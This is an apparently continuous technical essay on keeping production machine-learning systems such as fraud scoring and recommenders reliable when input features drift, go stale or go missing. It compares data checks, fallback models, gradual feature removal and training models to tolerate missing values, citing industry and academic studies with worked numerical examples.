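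Filtering training data too strictly can make a model less accurate. Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin (2025), in *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment*, found this at a Swedish steel plant, with a model that uses two minutes of pressure measurements from a vacuum pump to predict the lowest pressure the pump will reach. They scored data quality from 0 to 100 and trained the model only on data above a threshold. A threshold of 25 gave the most accurate predictions. Accuracy declined as they raised the threshold further, and fell most at 90, which removed about 47% of the data.

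The researchers attribute the decline to the loss of useful information. A more specific reason may be that a strict threshold discards data because they have drifted, since two of the score's five components measure how far the data have moved from a reference distribution. If so, the filter removed some of the examples the model most needed to keep up with the change.

Defenders of data checks reply that crude checks are at fault, and that better ones can be both sensitive and precise. GATE tries to achieve this by grouping features. Another approach is to give the check information from outside the data. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in the survey *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, argue that thresholds are often badly set because nobody has recorded what normal looks like. Engineers write rules such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, and record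 the reasons only in chat messages or personal notes. A check that used the marketing calendar could allow for the traffic that a campaign brings, and one that used the pipeline's error logs could give more weight to a shift that coincides with a failed job.

A third reply is to block only the abnormal features, so that training and serving can continue with the rest. In July 2024, Meta described a program that does this automatically for its advertising models. Separate checks prevent the models from learning from data whose labels have shifted abnormally. The program also evaluates in real time how much each feature matters to the predictions. A year earlier, Shankar and colleagues had ruled out weighting alerts by feature importance as impractical at Meta's scale, partly because importance changes whenever a model is retrained.

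The program's best-known component, Snapshot Validator, tests every new snapshot on held-back data before it serves any traffic. Meta reports that the validator covers more than 90% of its ads ranking models and reduced snapshot corruption by 74% in two years without slowing the release of new snapshots. Meta does not define corruption or report how many sound snapshots the validator rejected, so the objection about false alarms remains open. It also does not report how old the held-back data are. If they come from the same days as the training data, a corrupted snapshot could still pass.

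Few other companies have published even this much. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, the November 2026 review, found 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live use, and 45 offered no formal evaluation. Detection and alerting are now largely automatic, but people still choose most of the measures and write most of the schemas. The review lists several unsolved problems, including repeated false alarms, how to choose thresholds, and how to merge alerts that come from the same failure. GATE addressed the last of these within a single pipeline in 2023.

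Responding to an alarm is less automated than raising one. For conventional prediction models, the review found that the most common automatic response is retraining. That may be right if behavior has really changed, but if a corrupted feature triggered the alarm, retraining fits the model to the corrupted data.

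## The case for fallbacks and gradual changes around the model

When a check finds that the bank data are missing, the card issuer still has to answer the customer within a fraction of a second. Advocates of fallbacks argue that nobody can foresee every failure while training a model, so the software around it should have a tested response to each kind of failure. Polleti and colleagues, who built such a system at Trustly, plan for four kinds: a provider returns no data, the data arrive corrupted, the model service is down, or it is too slow. Better training can help only with missing and corrupted data.

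Polleti and colleagues also argue that a fallback model is more predictable. A model trained without the bank data performs the same whether the provider returns a null, a zero or last week's balance. They add that nobody can anticipate how much performance a main model will lose when a feature group fails. This is an overstatement, since engineers can measure the loss by deleting the group from test records, though the result holds only for that form of failure.

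### Default and last known values

The simplest way to handle a missing value is to replace it with a constant. Databricks' *Serve feature tables*, a guide to one commercial feature store, shows how engineers can set a default for each feature. In its example, an unknown age is set to 18 and a missing membership tier to "bronze". As with a zero for a missing bank balance, these defaults look the same as real values in the model's input. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* rules this out by requiring that missing values stay visible as nulls and that any code that fills them in be identical in training and serving.

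A constant default can also distort the average score. In the one-feature fraud model described earlier, 40% of payments follow recent activity and have a fraud rate of 0.2%, while the rest have a rate of 0.05%. If the activity feature fails for everyone, the model predicts 500 frauds per million payments with a default of "no activity" and 2,000 with a default of "activity". The true number is 1,100. Both totals are wrong because the model never learned a rate for payments whose activity is unknown. A fallback model trained without the feature would give every payment a score of 0.11%, which is right on average but doesn't separate risky payments from safe ones.

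For a feature that changes slowly, the last known value is usually a better substitute. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) measured the effect of using old values in search advertising at Yandex, where a large model condenses each user's long-term history into a list of numbers and the ranking system reads the stored copy. The deployed design improved a log-loss measure by 11.7 percentage points, and letting the stored copies age by five days reduced that gain by only 0.38 points. The engineers had trained the model on histories that stopped two days before each advertisement, so it had learned to work with some delay.

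Features that cover a short period go out of date much faster. Once a count of payments in the last hour is an hour old, it includes no payments from the most recent hour.

Serving the last known value is safe only with a limit on its age. A feature store returns old values without an error, so Aerospike's *Push sources and velocity features*, a tutorial on fraud features, recommends saving each value with the time it was computed. The scoring code can then check whether the value is older than the maximum age set for the model.

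Automatic deletion of old records is a weaker safeguard. In Aerospike's setup, several groups of features for one account can share a record with a single expiry time. Updating one group then keeps the others from being deleted, however old they are.

### How old is too old

Rajula calculates whether a feature value has passed its age limit. The value's age is at most L + W + d, where L is the ingestion lag, W is the window between recomputations and d is the scheduling delay. Rajula uses the term decision window, D, for the greatest age acceptable for a decision. The *freshness budget* is D minus the value's current age, and a value with a negative budget is too old to use.

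Some features can never meet their limit. The youngest value the store can return is one read immediately after a recomputation, and its age is already L + d. If D is smaller than that, every read is too old. Rajula writes the tolerance as a multiple of the worst-case age, D = m(L + W + d), so the condition becomes

m(L + W + d) < L + d, or m < (L + d)/(L + W + d).

With a lag of 15 seconds, a window of 10 seconds and a scheduling delay of 0.05 seconds, the threshold is 15.05/25.05, or about 0.60. If m is 0.5, the value can be at most about 12.5 seconds old for this decision, but every value is at least 15 seconds old. Recomputing the feature every second would not help, because the events take 15 seconds to arrive. The issuer would have to deliver them faster or accept an older count.

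Above the threshold, the feature is fresh enough for part of each cycle. If requests arrive at random moments, the share that get a usable value is (D − L − d)/W. In the same example with m = 0.8, this share is about half.

Tests can easily miss this. Rajula's first simulation read and recomputed a feature once a second, so every read came at the same favorable moment and none was too old at m = 0.7. Assuming a one-second lag and the same 0.05-second delay, the formula predicts that about 61% of randomly timed reads of that feature would be too old. Rajula measured 60% on a real pipeline, where reads and recomputations were timed independently.

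The harder choice is what to do with a value that is over its limit. Rajula compared two policies in a simulation with five features, each a count of recent events, and a rule that gave a positive decision if any count passed a fixed threshold. A decision was an error if it differed from the one the rule would have made with perfectly current counts. Under one policy, the system waited until every feature was fresh enough or a timeout expired. Under the other, it replaced each stale value with the last one that had been within its limit. The results for substitution were these:

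| Tolerance m | Features over their limit, out of five | Wrong decisions with substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40–0.50 | 5.0 | 92.2% |
| 0.51 | 4.2 | 10.3% |
| 0.52–0.60 | 3.1–3.2 | 0.4% |
| 0.61 | 2.7 | 0.4% |

Waiting kept errors at or below 2.4%, even at tighter limits, but added as much as several seconds to a request. Under substitution, errors jumped to 92% at 0.50, where the last usable feature drops out, not at the 0.60 threshold of the slowest feature. The rule needed only one count above its threshold, so it could still make nearly all decisions correctly with two of the five features.

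Rajula concludes that waiting is safer near the collapse. However, the comparison puts substitution at a disadvantage, because the last value within its limit can never be newer than the stale value it replaces, so the policy discards newer information in favor of older. Below all the thresholds, no value qualifies, and the system has nothing recent to substitute. A fallback that used other information, such as a model without the affected features, might do much better.

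The size of the jump also depends on the setup. When Rajula ran the substitution policy on real streaming and database software, errors reached 35% at m = 0.45 and fell to 1.5% at m = 0.50. All of these tests used synthetic events and a fixed rule in place of a trained model, so the error rates do not apply to a real fraud system. The threshold formula does not depend on the decision rule, and is more useful to an engineer choosing an age limit.

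A limit that works under light load can also fail under heavy load. Rajula kept m at 0.70, which normally gave an error rate of 0.4%, and increased the number of accounts sharing the machines that did the recomputation. Once jobs arrived faster than the machines could finish them, the queue made every feature older and the error rate again rose to 92%. Waiting worked better in this test too, but a card issuer that must respond within a few hundred milliseconds cannot wait several seconds for a fresh count.

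### Trustly's order of fallbacks

Trustly's system tries to find the best answer that is available within the time limit. One main model handles normal requests. Polleti and colleagues put three fallback steps behind it:

1. **A model without the missing group.** If a bank fails to supply data, the system sends the request to a model that the team trained without the affected features. Training it separately lets the remaining features take on new weights.
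2. **A retry, or another working model.** If the main model fails to respond, the system can call it again or use any other model that is running. The decision takes into account the details of the payment, the chance that another attempt will also fail, and the extra delay.
3. **A minimal model inside the application.** If every model service is down, the application server uses a small model built into its own code. This model reads fewer features and needs little memory.

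The time limit makes the second step difficult. Three 100-millisecond attempts would use up the 300-millisecond limit, so an engineer who wants a fallback score has to stop after one retry and keep the last 100 milliseconds for the fallback model. Alternatively, the engineer can start both models at once, so that the fallback score is ready if the main model times out.

Running fallback models in parallel saves time but adds model calls. For a bank with 4.2 million payments a day, calling one fallback model alongside every request adds 4.2 million calls a day, while doing so only for the largest 5% of payments adds 210,000. Polleti and colleagues favor such a restriction because the loss from a missed fraud is proportional to the payment amount.

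The Amazon Web Services guide *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the timeout at the response time that 99.9% of requests meet. Three attempts in a row would then fail only once in a billion requests if failures were independent, but under heavy load they are far from independent. Trustly's traffic jumps during American football games because some of its customers are gambling companies, and a retry sent during such a peak adds to the load that caused the timeout.

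AWS gives an extreme example with five layers of software, each of which tries a failed call three times. An overloaded database at the bottom receives 3⁵, or 243, times its normal load. AWS recommends retrying at only one layer, spacing attempts at increasing and partly random intervals, and capping the total number of retries. A payment system with 300 milliseconds to respond has little time to space out retries, so it depends mostly on the cap.

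#### How many fallback models

A team could in principle train a fallback for every combination of missing groups. Polleti and colleagues give the maximum for N groups as N factorial, but the correct number is 2^N − 2. Each group is either present or absent, which gives 2^N combinations, and the count excludes the complete set, which the main model already covers, and the empty set. The error does not show in their example because both formulas give six for three groups. With ten groups, the maximum is 1,022, whereas ten factorial is 3,628,800.

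Even 1,022 models are far too many to maintain. The smallest set that covers every partial failure has N models, each using a single group, but those models would be weak in the common case where only one group is missing. Trustly instead trained fallbacks that each leave out one group and added the minimal model, which makes eleven models for ten groups.

If each of the ten groups is unavailable 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is missing in about 1% of requests and two or more are missing in about 0.0045%. The eleven models therefore handle nearly all the failures well. The estimate is optimistic, because groups that share a network or a database fail together. Polleti and colleagues also suggest removing models that add nothing. If a model using only group C does as well as one using B and C, the team should keep the C model, because it also works when B fails.

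#### What the fallbacks lose

Polleti and colleagues measured the loss using the area under the precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds the model flags. The curve shows how precision changes as a lower threshold raises recall, so a larger area means the issuer can catch more fraud with fewer false alarms.

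The worst fallback model lost 9.09% of PR-AUC compared with the main model, and the minimal model lost 58.06%. If these are relative losses and the main model had a PR-AUC of 0.50, the worst fallback would score about 0.45 and the minimal model 0.21. The second step avoids the minimal model's larger loss whenever a retry or another model can handle the request. Trustly reports that less than 0.00001% of its volume reaches the minimal model. It does not report how a tolerant model would have performed with the same data missing.

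### Fallbacks that make matters worse

A payment always needs a decision, but other products can sometimes give a generic answer or none. *Recommender systems*, a 2021 article by the design-software company Canva, describes both. If the model that personalizes the template page returns nothing, Canva shows popular templates for the user's language, region and device. Another feature, which suggests elements for a design, disappears from the screen when it has no recommendations. Canva's engineers reason that an irrelevant suggestion can be worse than an empty space.

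Each of Canva's models also has its own off switch, because traffic often peaks while most of the engineers, who are in Australia, are asleep. The engineer on call usually prefers to restore the model's previous version, which keeps recommendations personal. That does not help when the company has reached its cloud provider's limit on machines, since an older version receives just as many requests. The engineer then switches the model off, and users get the generic recommendations.

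Amazon's engineers are much more skeptical of fallbacks and almost never use them, according to AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. Their main example is an outage around 2001, after Amazon's website began showing shipping speeds for every product. Each web server read the speeds from a cache, a fast local copy, and queried the supply-chain database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. This took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which needed the same database. Without the fallback, shoppers would have lost only the shipping speeds.

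The fraud system would face a similar danger if its scoring code read account histories from the issuer's main database whenever the feature store went down. Falling back to a constant, or to a minimal model inside the application, avoids this problem because it puts no load on another service. The lesson from 2001 therefore applies most strongly to retries and to fallbacks that fetch data from elsewhere.

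AWS also objects that fallback code rarely runs, so its bugs can stay hidden for years. This applies to Trustly's minimal model. A share of 0.00001% is one payment in ten million, so at five million payments a month the model would score fewer than one every two months. Polleti and colleagues mention the figure to show that the model's poor accuracy hardly matters, but it also means that live traffic rarely tests the model. A changed input format could break it long before anyone needed it.

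Advocates of fallbacks largely accept this point. SE-ML's *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference*, an entry in a catalog of engineering practices, recommends a sequence of fallbacks but warns that an untested one is worse than none. It advises teams to maintain fallback models as carefully as the main one and to log every activation. Similarly, Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* reports that the company's search engineers planned for overload by having the system search a smaller part of the index, and tested the system with more traffic than its rated capacity.

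If a system must have a fallback, AWS suggests running it continuously alongside the main method and sometimes choosing its answer at random. For example, a bank with 4.2 million daily payments and a fraud rate of 0.08% sees 3,360 frauds a day. If it sent 1% of payments to the fallback model, that model would handle about 34 of the frauds. Even if the fallback missed a tenth of those and the main model would have caught every one it missed, the bank would miss only three or four more frauds a day. Running the fallback in shadow mode would avoid these extra misses, but it would not test the switch from one model to the other.

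Making the main path more reliable can also remove the need for a fallback. Amazon, for example, sends access credentials to its servers well before they need them, and the credentials stay valid for many hours. An issuer could similarly fetch some account data in advance. The data would be less fresh, so this approach suits a ninety-day spending average much better than a count of payments in the last hour.

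### Removing a feature gradually

Engineers sometimes remove inputs on purpose, because a feature costs too much to compute or a privacy rule forbids it. A model that relies on the feature then loses it as it would in an outage, except that the engineers can choose how quickly. They usually do this slowly. At Pinterest, according to *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026), engineers retrain the model without the feature, typically for days, and then compare it with the current model on live traffic for several weeks.

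Meta avoids the separate retraining by withdrawing features gradually. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between the feature store and the ranking model. Engineers give it a start date and a daily rate, and it withholds the feature from a growing share of requests. Tested rates range from 1% to 10% a day, which would remove a feature that every request has today in 100 days and ten days respectively. The program can also change a feature's values instead of withholding them, for example to move from one version of the feature to another.

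The method works because Meta's models keep training on new logs. When a feature is removed at 2% a day, 98% of requests still have it on the first day, and in the next training run the model can learn from the other 2% how to predict without it. If the feature is removed all at once, the model has no chance to learn this beforehand.

For this to work, the logs must contain the altered values that the model received. If they kept the original values, each new snapshot would learn to rely on a feature that fewer and fewer requests had. The program would then create the training-serving skew that logging is meant to prevent.

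Di and colleagues compared abrupt and gradual removal of the 50 most important sparse features (inputs, such as identifiers, that can take many values) on live advertising traffic. Abrupt removal reduced performance by 0.83% during the rollout, and gradual removal reduced it by 0.37%. After abrupt removal, the model needed 7 to 10 billion additional training examples to recover from a spike in errors. In offline tests, gradual removal roughly halved the daily rise in normalised entropy.

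Some of the remaining 0.37% loss will probably pass as the model adapts, but some may be permanent because the removed features carried information that no other input supplies. Fading can reduce only the temporary part, and it does not show which features should be removed.

Meta has used the method on 275 features since 2024 and estimates that it avoided about 140 retraining runs. During a rollout, the program monitors normalised entropy and business results, and it can pause automatically or restore the original values immediately. Restoring the feature does not undo what the model has learned in the meantime, so it is safer to reverse early.

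The method requires engineers to first run a live trial to find a safe rate, and then to train the model frequently. If a model trains only once a quarter, a feature that fades at 2% a day will be gone before the next version can adapt to its absence. Di and colleagues also warn that a feature with strong interactions may still need explicit retraining, because a small loss of coverage can have a disproportionate effect.

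Because of these requirements, fading suits planned removals but not sudden outages. When the bank-data provider goes down, coverage falls to zero within minutes, and the issuer has no values to supply to the other 98% of requests. Even at Meta's fastest rate, which it reserves for tests and urgent cases such as privacy removals, fading takes ten days. An outage needs a response prepared in advance, such as a fallback model or a recent stored value.

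Fading a feature back in might still help after a long outage. By then, recurring training will have adapted the model to the feature's absence, and a sudden return would change the model's inputs a second time, as happened when Facebook's engineers repaired the app's sound. A gradual return would allow time for training to readjust the model. Di and colleagues describe fading in new versions of features this way, but they report no trial with a feature that had failed and come back.

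## The case for training models to tolerate missing inputs

Advocates of tolerant models want training to prepare a model for sudden input failures, as fading does for planned removals. They add examples with missing inputs to ordinary training so that the model can still make useful predictions when the bank-data provider goes down. The issuer then doesn't need to maintain a second model or a rule for switching to it.

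### The best prediction when a value is missing

Let X_obs be the feature values that are present and M the pattern of gaps. Under squared-error loss, the best prediction is E[Y | X_obs, M], the average of the outcome Y among cases with the same present values and the same gaps. For a yes-or-no outcome such as fraud, this average is a probability. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) point out in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* that d features have 2^d possible patterns, each with its own prediction function. If the features fall into three groups and each group is always missing or present as a whole, there are only eight patterns.

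A small example shows how much the pattern matters. Suppose Y = X1 + X2, where X1 and X2 are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. When both are present, the prediction X1 + X2 is exact. Now suppose X2 goes missing for reasons unrelated to either value.

- If the system replaces X2 with its mean of zero, the model predicts X1. The error is X2 itself, so the mean squared error is 1.
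- If an engineer refits the weights for this pattern, X1 can partly stand in for X2. The average of X2 for a given X1 is 0.8X1, so the best prediction is 1.8X1. The mean squared error is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36.

One way to get these refitted weights is to train a separate model for each pattern of missing inputs, as *Missing Data and Prediction* (Mercaldo and Blume, 2017) proposes. The goal of training a tolerant model is to match that accuracy with a single model.

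### Filling the gap with an estimate

Imputation can also reach 0.36 here. If the system fills in X2 with its expected value, 0.8X1, the original weights give 1.8X1 without refitting. Le Morvan and colleagues show that this holds whenever the outcome is a linear function of the features.

Imputing a missing input's expected value gives biased predictions for most curved functions. Suppose Y = X2². For a given X1, the missing X2 varies around 0.8X1 with variance 0.36, so the average of X2² is 0.64X1² + 0.36. Squaring the imputed value, 0.8X1, gives 0.64X1², which is 0.36 too low. In general, the error is roughly half the function's second derivative times the variance of the missing value. Imputation therefore does little harm if the function is nearly straight or the other features predict the missing value well.

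Training the model on imputed data can correct this error. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, proved that even filling every gap with the mean gives the best possible predictions if the gaps are uninformative, the model is flexible enough and the training data grow without limit. Le Morvan and colleagues extended the result to any cause of missing values and almost any way of filling them in.

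The result holds because a model can still tell which rows were filled in. Mean imputation sets X2 to exactly zero in every row where it was missing, while an observed value of a continuous feature is almost never exactly zero. A flexible model can therefore learn to predict 1.8X1 whenever X2 is exactly zero. Bank balances do not fit this assumption because many accounts really are empty, and no amount of training data would let the model distinguish them from missing balances filled with zero.

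The theorem also doesn't cover how much data the model needs. In the X2² example, the model must predict X2² for a real value but X2² + 0.36 for an imputed one, and many models need a lot of data to learn such a jump. Le Morvan and colleagues proposed training the imputation and the prediction together, using a neural network called NeuMiss. In their simulations, this did better than imputing first and then predicting.

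Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, measured how much predictions improve when imputation is more accurate. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values at random from 19 datasets and combined four imputation methods with three prediction models. They scored both imputation and prediction by R², the share of variance explained. Raising the R² of the imputed values by 0.1 typically raised the R² of the predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, a widely used model built from decision trees, raising imputation R² by 0.3 raised prediction R² by only about 0.0075.

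Random gaps are the most favorable case for imputation. When the researchers made high values more likely to be missing, better imputation made XGBoost's predictions slightly worse on average, unless the model also had missing-value indicators. Their explanation is that mean imputation makes the filled-in values easy to recognize, whereas realistic estimates hide which values were missing.

Outages also make imputation harder because when a whole feature group fails, the features that best predict a missing value often disappear with it. Le Morvan and Varoquaux deleted each value independently, so related features were usually still available. The more elaborate methods can also be slow. Mertens (2026), in *On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels*, averages predictions over 1,000 imputed copies of the data, which would be hard to do within a 300-millisecond payment decision.

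### Indicators and decision trees

A missing-value indicator is cheap to add, but its effect depends on the model. In a linear model, it adds a fixed amount to the prediction whenever the value is missing. That is no help in the two-variable example, where the prediction needs a larger weight on X1. The model also needs the product of the indicator and X1. If M2 is 1 when X2 is missing and 0 otherwise, and the system fills the gap with zero, then

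prediction = X1 + X2 + 0.8 × M2 × X1

is exact when both values are present and has an error of 0.36 when X2 is missing.

Mertens shows that in logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, adding every product of missingness indicators and features is equivalent to fitting a separate model for each pattern of missing values. This requires enough cases of both outcomes in each pattern. In one of Mertens's simulations, with 200 patients and 10% missing values, even the model with indicators but no products failed to fit properly in 923 of 1,000 runs. Neither model can handle a pattern that first appears in live use.

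Neural networks and decision trees can form such products themselves, which may explain why indicators generally improved predictions in Le Morvan and Varoquaux's benchmark even when the gaps were random and carried no information about the outcome. They suggest that the indicator lets a model switch between one rule for real values and another for imputed ones. To test this, they shuffled the indicators within each row, which kept the number of gaps but hid which features were missing. Shuffling made the neural networks less accurate but did not change XGBoost's accuracy.

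Decision trees can also handle missing values without imputation. A tree splits the data repeatedly, for example into payments above and below €50. If the amount is missing, the tree can send the payment to either side, or it can split on whether the amount is missing. The training procedure keeps the option with the smallest error. Josse and colleagues recommend this method, called "missing incorporated in attribute", because it works whether or not the gaps are informative. XGBoost has the method built in. With half the values missing and no missing-value indicators, no imputation method in the benchmark improved on missing incorporated in attribute.

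A decision tree can learn where to send missing values only if its training data contain some. If every training record includes a bank balance, for example, nothing in the data favors either branch for records without one. A model that accepts nulls without an error can therefore still predict badly during its first data outage.

*Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* instead penalizes a model for relying on features that are often missing. Suppose the bank balance is missing at random in 2% of payments. A tree that uses it for every payment relies on a missing value in 2% of predictions, while a tree that uses it for one payment in ten does so in 0.2%. The paper proves that no model that uses the feature equally often can have a lower rate. If the balance were missing from every payment, the second tree would still have all the inputs it uses for nine payments in ten.

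### Deleting inputs during training

Historical records may contain few gaps, so engineers create them by deleting inputs at random during training. In the two-variable example, suppose that they set X2 to zero in 10% of the training rows and fit one linear model without an indicator. The weights w1 and w2 minimize

0.9 × E[(Y − w1X1 − w2X2)²] + 0.1 × E[(Y − w1X1)²].

The solution is about 1.19 for X1 and 0.85 for X2. The table compares it with other ways of training.

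| Training | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Error, both present | Error, X2 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X2 deleted in 10% of rows | 1.19 | 0.85 | 0.013 | 0.73 |
| X2 deleted in 50% of rows | 1.59 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Smallest possible worst-case error | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Separate weights for each pattern | 1, or 1.80 if X2 is missing | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |

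If X2 is missing in 10% of live requests, the average error is 0.100 without deletion, 0.085 with 10% deletion and 0.036 with separate weights. If X2 is never missing in live use, the 10% deletion raises the average error by 0.013.

This trade-off arises because the model must use the same pair of weights for both patterns. A model that also includes the product of the indicator and X1 can match the last row of the table at any deletion rate, as long as it is trained on enough examples of each pattern. Deletion during training should therefore hurt a flexible model with indicators less than it hurts a simple one.

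van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, showed that engineers can calculate such weights without generating any damaged copies of the data. For squared error, a linear model needs only the mean and variance of each feature after random deletion. One of their examples is a search engine that drops a feature if computing it takes too long. Its engineers can measure how often this happens and use the same deletion rate in training.

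Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, instead trained spam filters and digit recognizers for the worst case, in which an opponent deletes the features whose loss does the most damage. The fourth row of the table is a simple version of this, in which the opponent can delete only X2. It gives the lowest possible error when X2 is missing, but the error is 0.23 even on days when nothing is wrong.

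van der Maaten and colleagues object that such worst cases are rare in practice. *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015) compared the two approaches on handwritten digits and found that random deletion in training gave consistently lower error than the worst-case method, especially when more than half of the inputs were missing. The test favored random training, however, because it also deleted inputs at random. The researchers tuned the models on validation data with the same share of inputs deleted, which an engineer preparing for an unknown outage could not do.

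A provider outage removes a known set of features together, so the most realistic way to prepare a model for one is to delete that whole set during training.

#### Recent history at eBay

*Personalized Embedding-based e-Commerce Recommendations at eBay* (Wang, Brovman and Madhvanath, 2021) describes a model that recommends items based on what a user has viewed and searched for in the past 30 days. The live system processed this history once a day, so the latest activity was often missing.

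The engineers measured the damage by Recall@20, the share of clicked items that appear among the model's top 20 recommendations. It was 0.9 with the full history, 0.62 without the last five minutes and 0.45 without the last hour. They then trained new models without the most recent activity, omitting periods that ranged from ten minutes to a day. With the last hour missing at prediction time, all of these models scored 0.56. The 0.9 overstates how well the model picks items from a large catalog, since its Recall@20 was 0.13 in a separate test with 10 million candidates.

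The new models did worse when the history was complete, and the drop grew with the length of the period they left out. The engineers chose the ten-minute version because it had the largest area under the curve of recall against missing time. That criterion does not weight gaps by how often they occur. With daily updates, many real gaps must have lasted hours, so a version trained for longer gaps might have suited the live system better.

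#### Missing text and images

In *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation* (August 2026), Yang and Zhang delete whole types of input from recommenders that predict a shopper's next item. These models use the sequence of earlier items, with each item's identity, picture and text. Real catalogs have large gaps in such data. For example, 48.3% of items in one Amazon dataset of beauty products have no text.

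For each training example, Yang and Zhang's method erases all the pictures in the shopper's history with probability 0.3 and, independently, all the text with the same probability. It erases them across the whole history because real gaps tend to affect an entire product category or data source. Yang and Zhang measure the hit rate, the share of cases in which the item the shopper chose is among the top ten recommendations.

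On a dataset of scientific products, removing all text cut an ordinary model's hit rate from 6.18% to 2.45%. With the new training, the hit rate fell only from 6.31% to 5.22%. In a harsher test, where each item's picture and text each had a 95% chance of being missing, the new model kept 61% of its full accuracy, compared with 22% for the ordinary one. Both models still had the item identities, so they lost far less than 95% of their information.

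Robustness improved in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy with complete data rose by an average of 0.8%, and the largest loss was 4.4%. The loss was greater on the beauty dataset, which was not among the 16. The researchers also tested an extra training step on that dataset, which teaches the model to reconstruct text from pictures and pictures from text.

| Training, beauty products | Hit rate, complete data | Hit rate, no text | Share kept |
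|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.72% | 0.31% | 43% |
| With deletion | 0.63% | 0.57% | 90% |
| With deletion and reconstruction | 0.52% | 0.51% | 98% |

Yang and Zhang present the rise from 90% to 98% in the share of the hit rate kept as an improvement. However, the model with reconstruction has a lower hit rate both with and without missing data, and the share rises only because the hit rate on complete data falls further. The table also shows that deletion alone reduced the hit rate on complete data by an eighth. A comparison of tolerant models therefore needs the accuracy with and without missing data, as well as the ratio between them.

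Varying the deletion rate during training avoids having to choose a single rate. *SHIFT* (2026) did this for a model that predicts patients' survival from 197 genomic features. The trained model could predict survival for a group of US patients whose data lacked many of the features, without imputation.

### Treating wrong values as missing

Training a model to tolerate missing inputs helps only with gaps it can detect, so a wrong value can still do as much harm as it would in any other model. *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems* (Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski, 2020) describes an Amazon system that dealt with this by converting suspicious values into missing ones. The system predicted the share of scheduled hours that warehouse employees would work.

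Many values are missing for ordinary reasons, such as a shift that does not run at weekends. The model is a neural network called DeepAR. Its training excludes the prediction error at missing points, a technique known as masking the loss, because the model would otherwise learn to reproduce invented values. The model also receives an indicator that marks each gap, and it fills the gap with its current estimate so that it can continue to the next time step. The engineers also warn that testing on data with imputed values favors models that resemble the imputation method.

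The engineers then used the same mechanism for anomalies. Each week, the system compared actual attendance with the previous week's forecast. If the difference exceeded a fixed threshold, it recorded the attendance as missing. When one warehouse closed for a week, attendance arrived as zeros, and the mean absolute error of the next forecast was 0.19. Treating those zeros as missing reduced the error to 0.04. This is a single example, and the engineers give no average over many incidents.

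The method can mistake a real and lasting change for an anomaly. If the system kept deleting the new values, the model would never learn from them. The engineers therefore treated a long anomaly as a real change and kept its values, so someone had to flag long closures by hand. Writing during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, they found that human experts were forecasting better than automated systems.

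The engineers also retrained the model every week, which reduced its weighted error by 3.9% on average. But retraining could change a forecast even when the data had hardly changed, because of random variation in training. Averaging the parameters of several of the best versions from a training run reduced the spread of forecasts across ten reruns by 42.2%. Overall, the automatic system's forecasts were 0.18% more accurate than those that planners could override, but its main benefit was that it needed almost no manual work.

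### When the reason for the gaps changes

The most serious objection to tolerant models is that they learn from gaps in the training data, while an outage produces gaps for a different reason. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, call this missingness shift. The true features and outcomes keep the same distribution, and only the process that hides values changes.

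Their example comes from a US healthcare provider. Only 40.5% of the adults it had tested for COVID-19 had a vaccination on record, although at least 75.7% of adults in the region had received a dose. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the data would change suddenly even though the patients' health had not. The records had no missing-value indicator, so an unvaccinated patient looked the same as one whose vaccination nobody had reported.

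Without indicators, missing inputs can increase a model's error without limit. Suppose that X2 = −3X1 + noise and Y = 3X1 + X2 + noise, where X1 and both noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The effects of X1 on Y cancel out, so Y has a variance of only 2, and always predicting its mean gives a mean squared error of 2. A model trained on complete data learns the weights 3 and 1. If X1 then goes missing and the pipeline records it as zero, the error rises to 10, five times the error from always predicting the mean.

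Zhou and colleagues' result is much more reassuring for models that receive indicators of which values are missing. The best prediction for each combination of values and gaps stays the same when the pattern of gaps shifts, as long as the gaps are random or depend only on features that are always present. The training data must also contain the patterns that occur later. Deleting whole feature groups at random during training can provide them.

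The earlier fraud example violates the first condition because thieves refuse the bank lookup more often. A model that has learned the 1% fraud rate among refusals also applies that rate during an outage, when the true rate is 0.1%.

One response to missingness shift is to ignore the pattern of missing values and predict only from the values that are present. Catoire and colleagues explain that the shift doesn't affect such a prediction if the model learns it correctly. However, the model loses any information the pattern carries about the outcome, and learning the prediction takes stronger assumptions because no training record shows the value that was missing alongside the outcome.

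The fraud example shows roughly when the first drawback is worth accepting. A model that ignores the pattern gives payments without bank data a score of 0.1%. This is right during an outage but ten times too low on ordinary days, when 2% of customers refuse the lookup. If the models use only these rates, ignoring the pattern gives a lower average log loss only when outages affect more than about 4% of payments, or roughly an hour a day. Few providers are that unreliable, so using the indicator usually gives the lower average loss. But its errors are concentrated in outages, when the issuer may block many honest customers at once.

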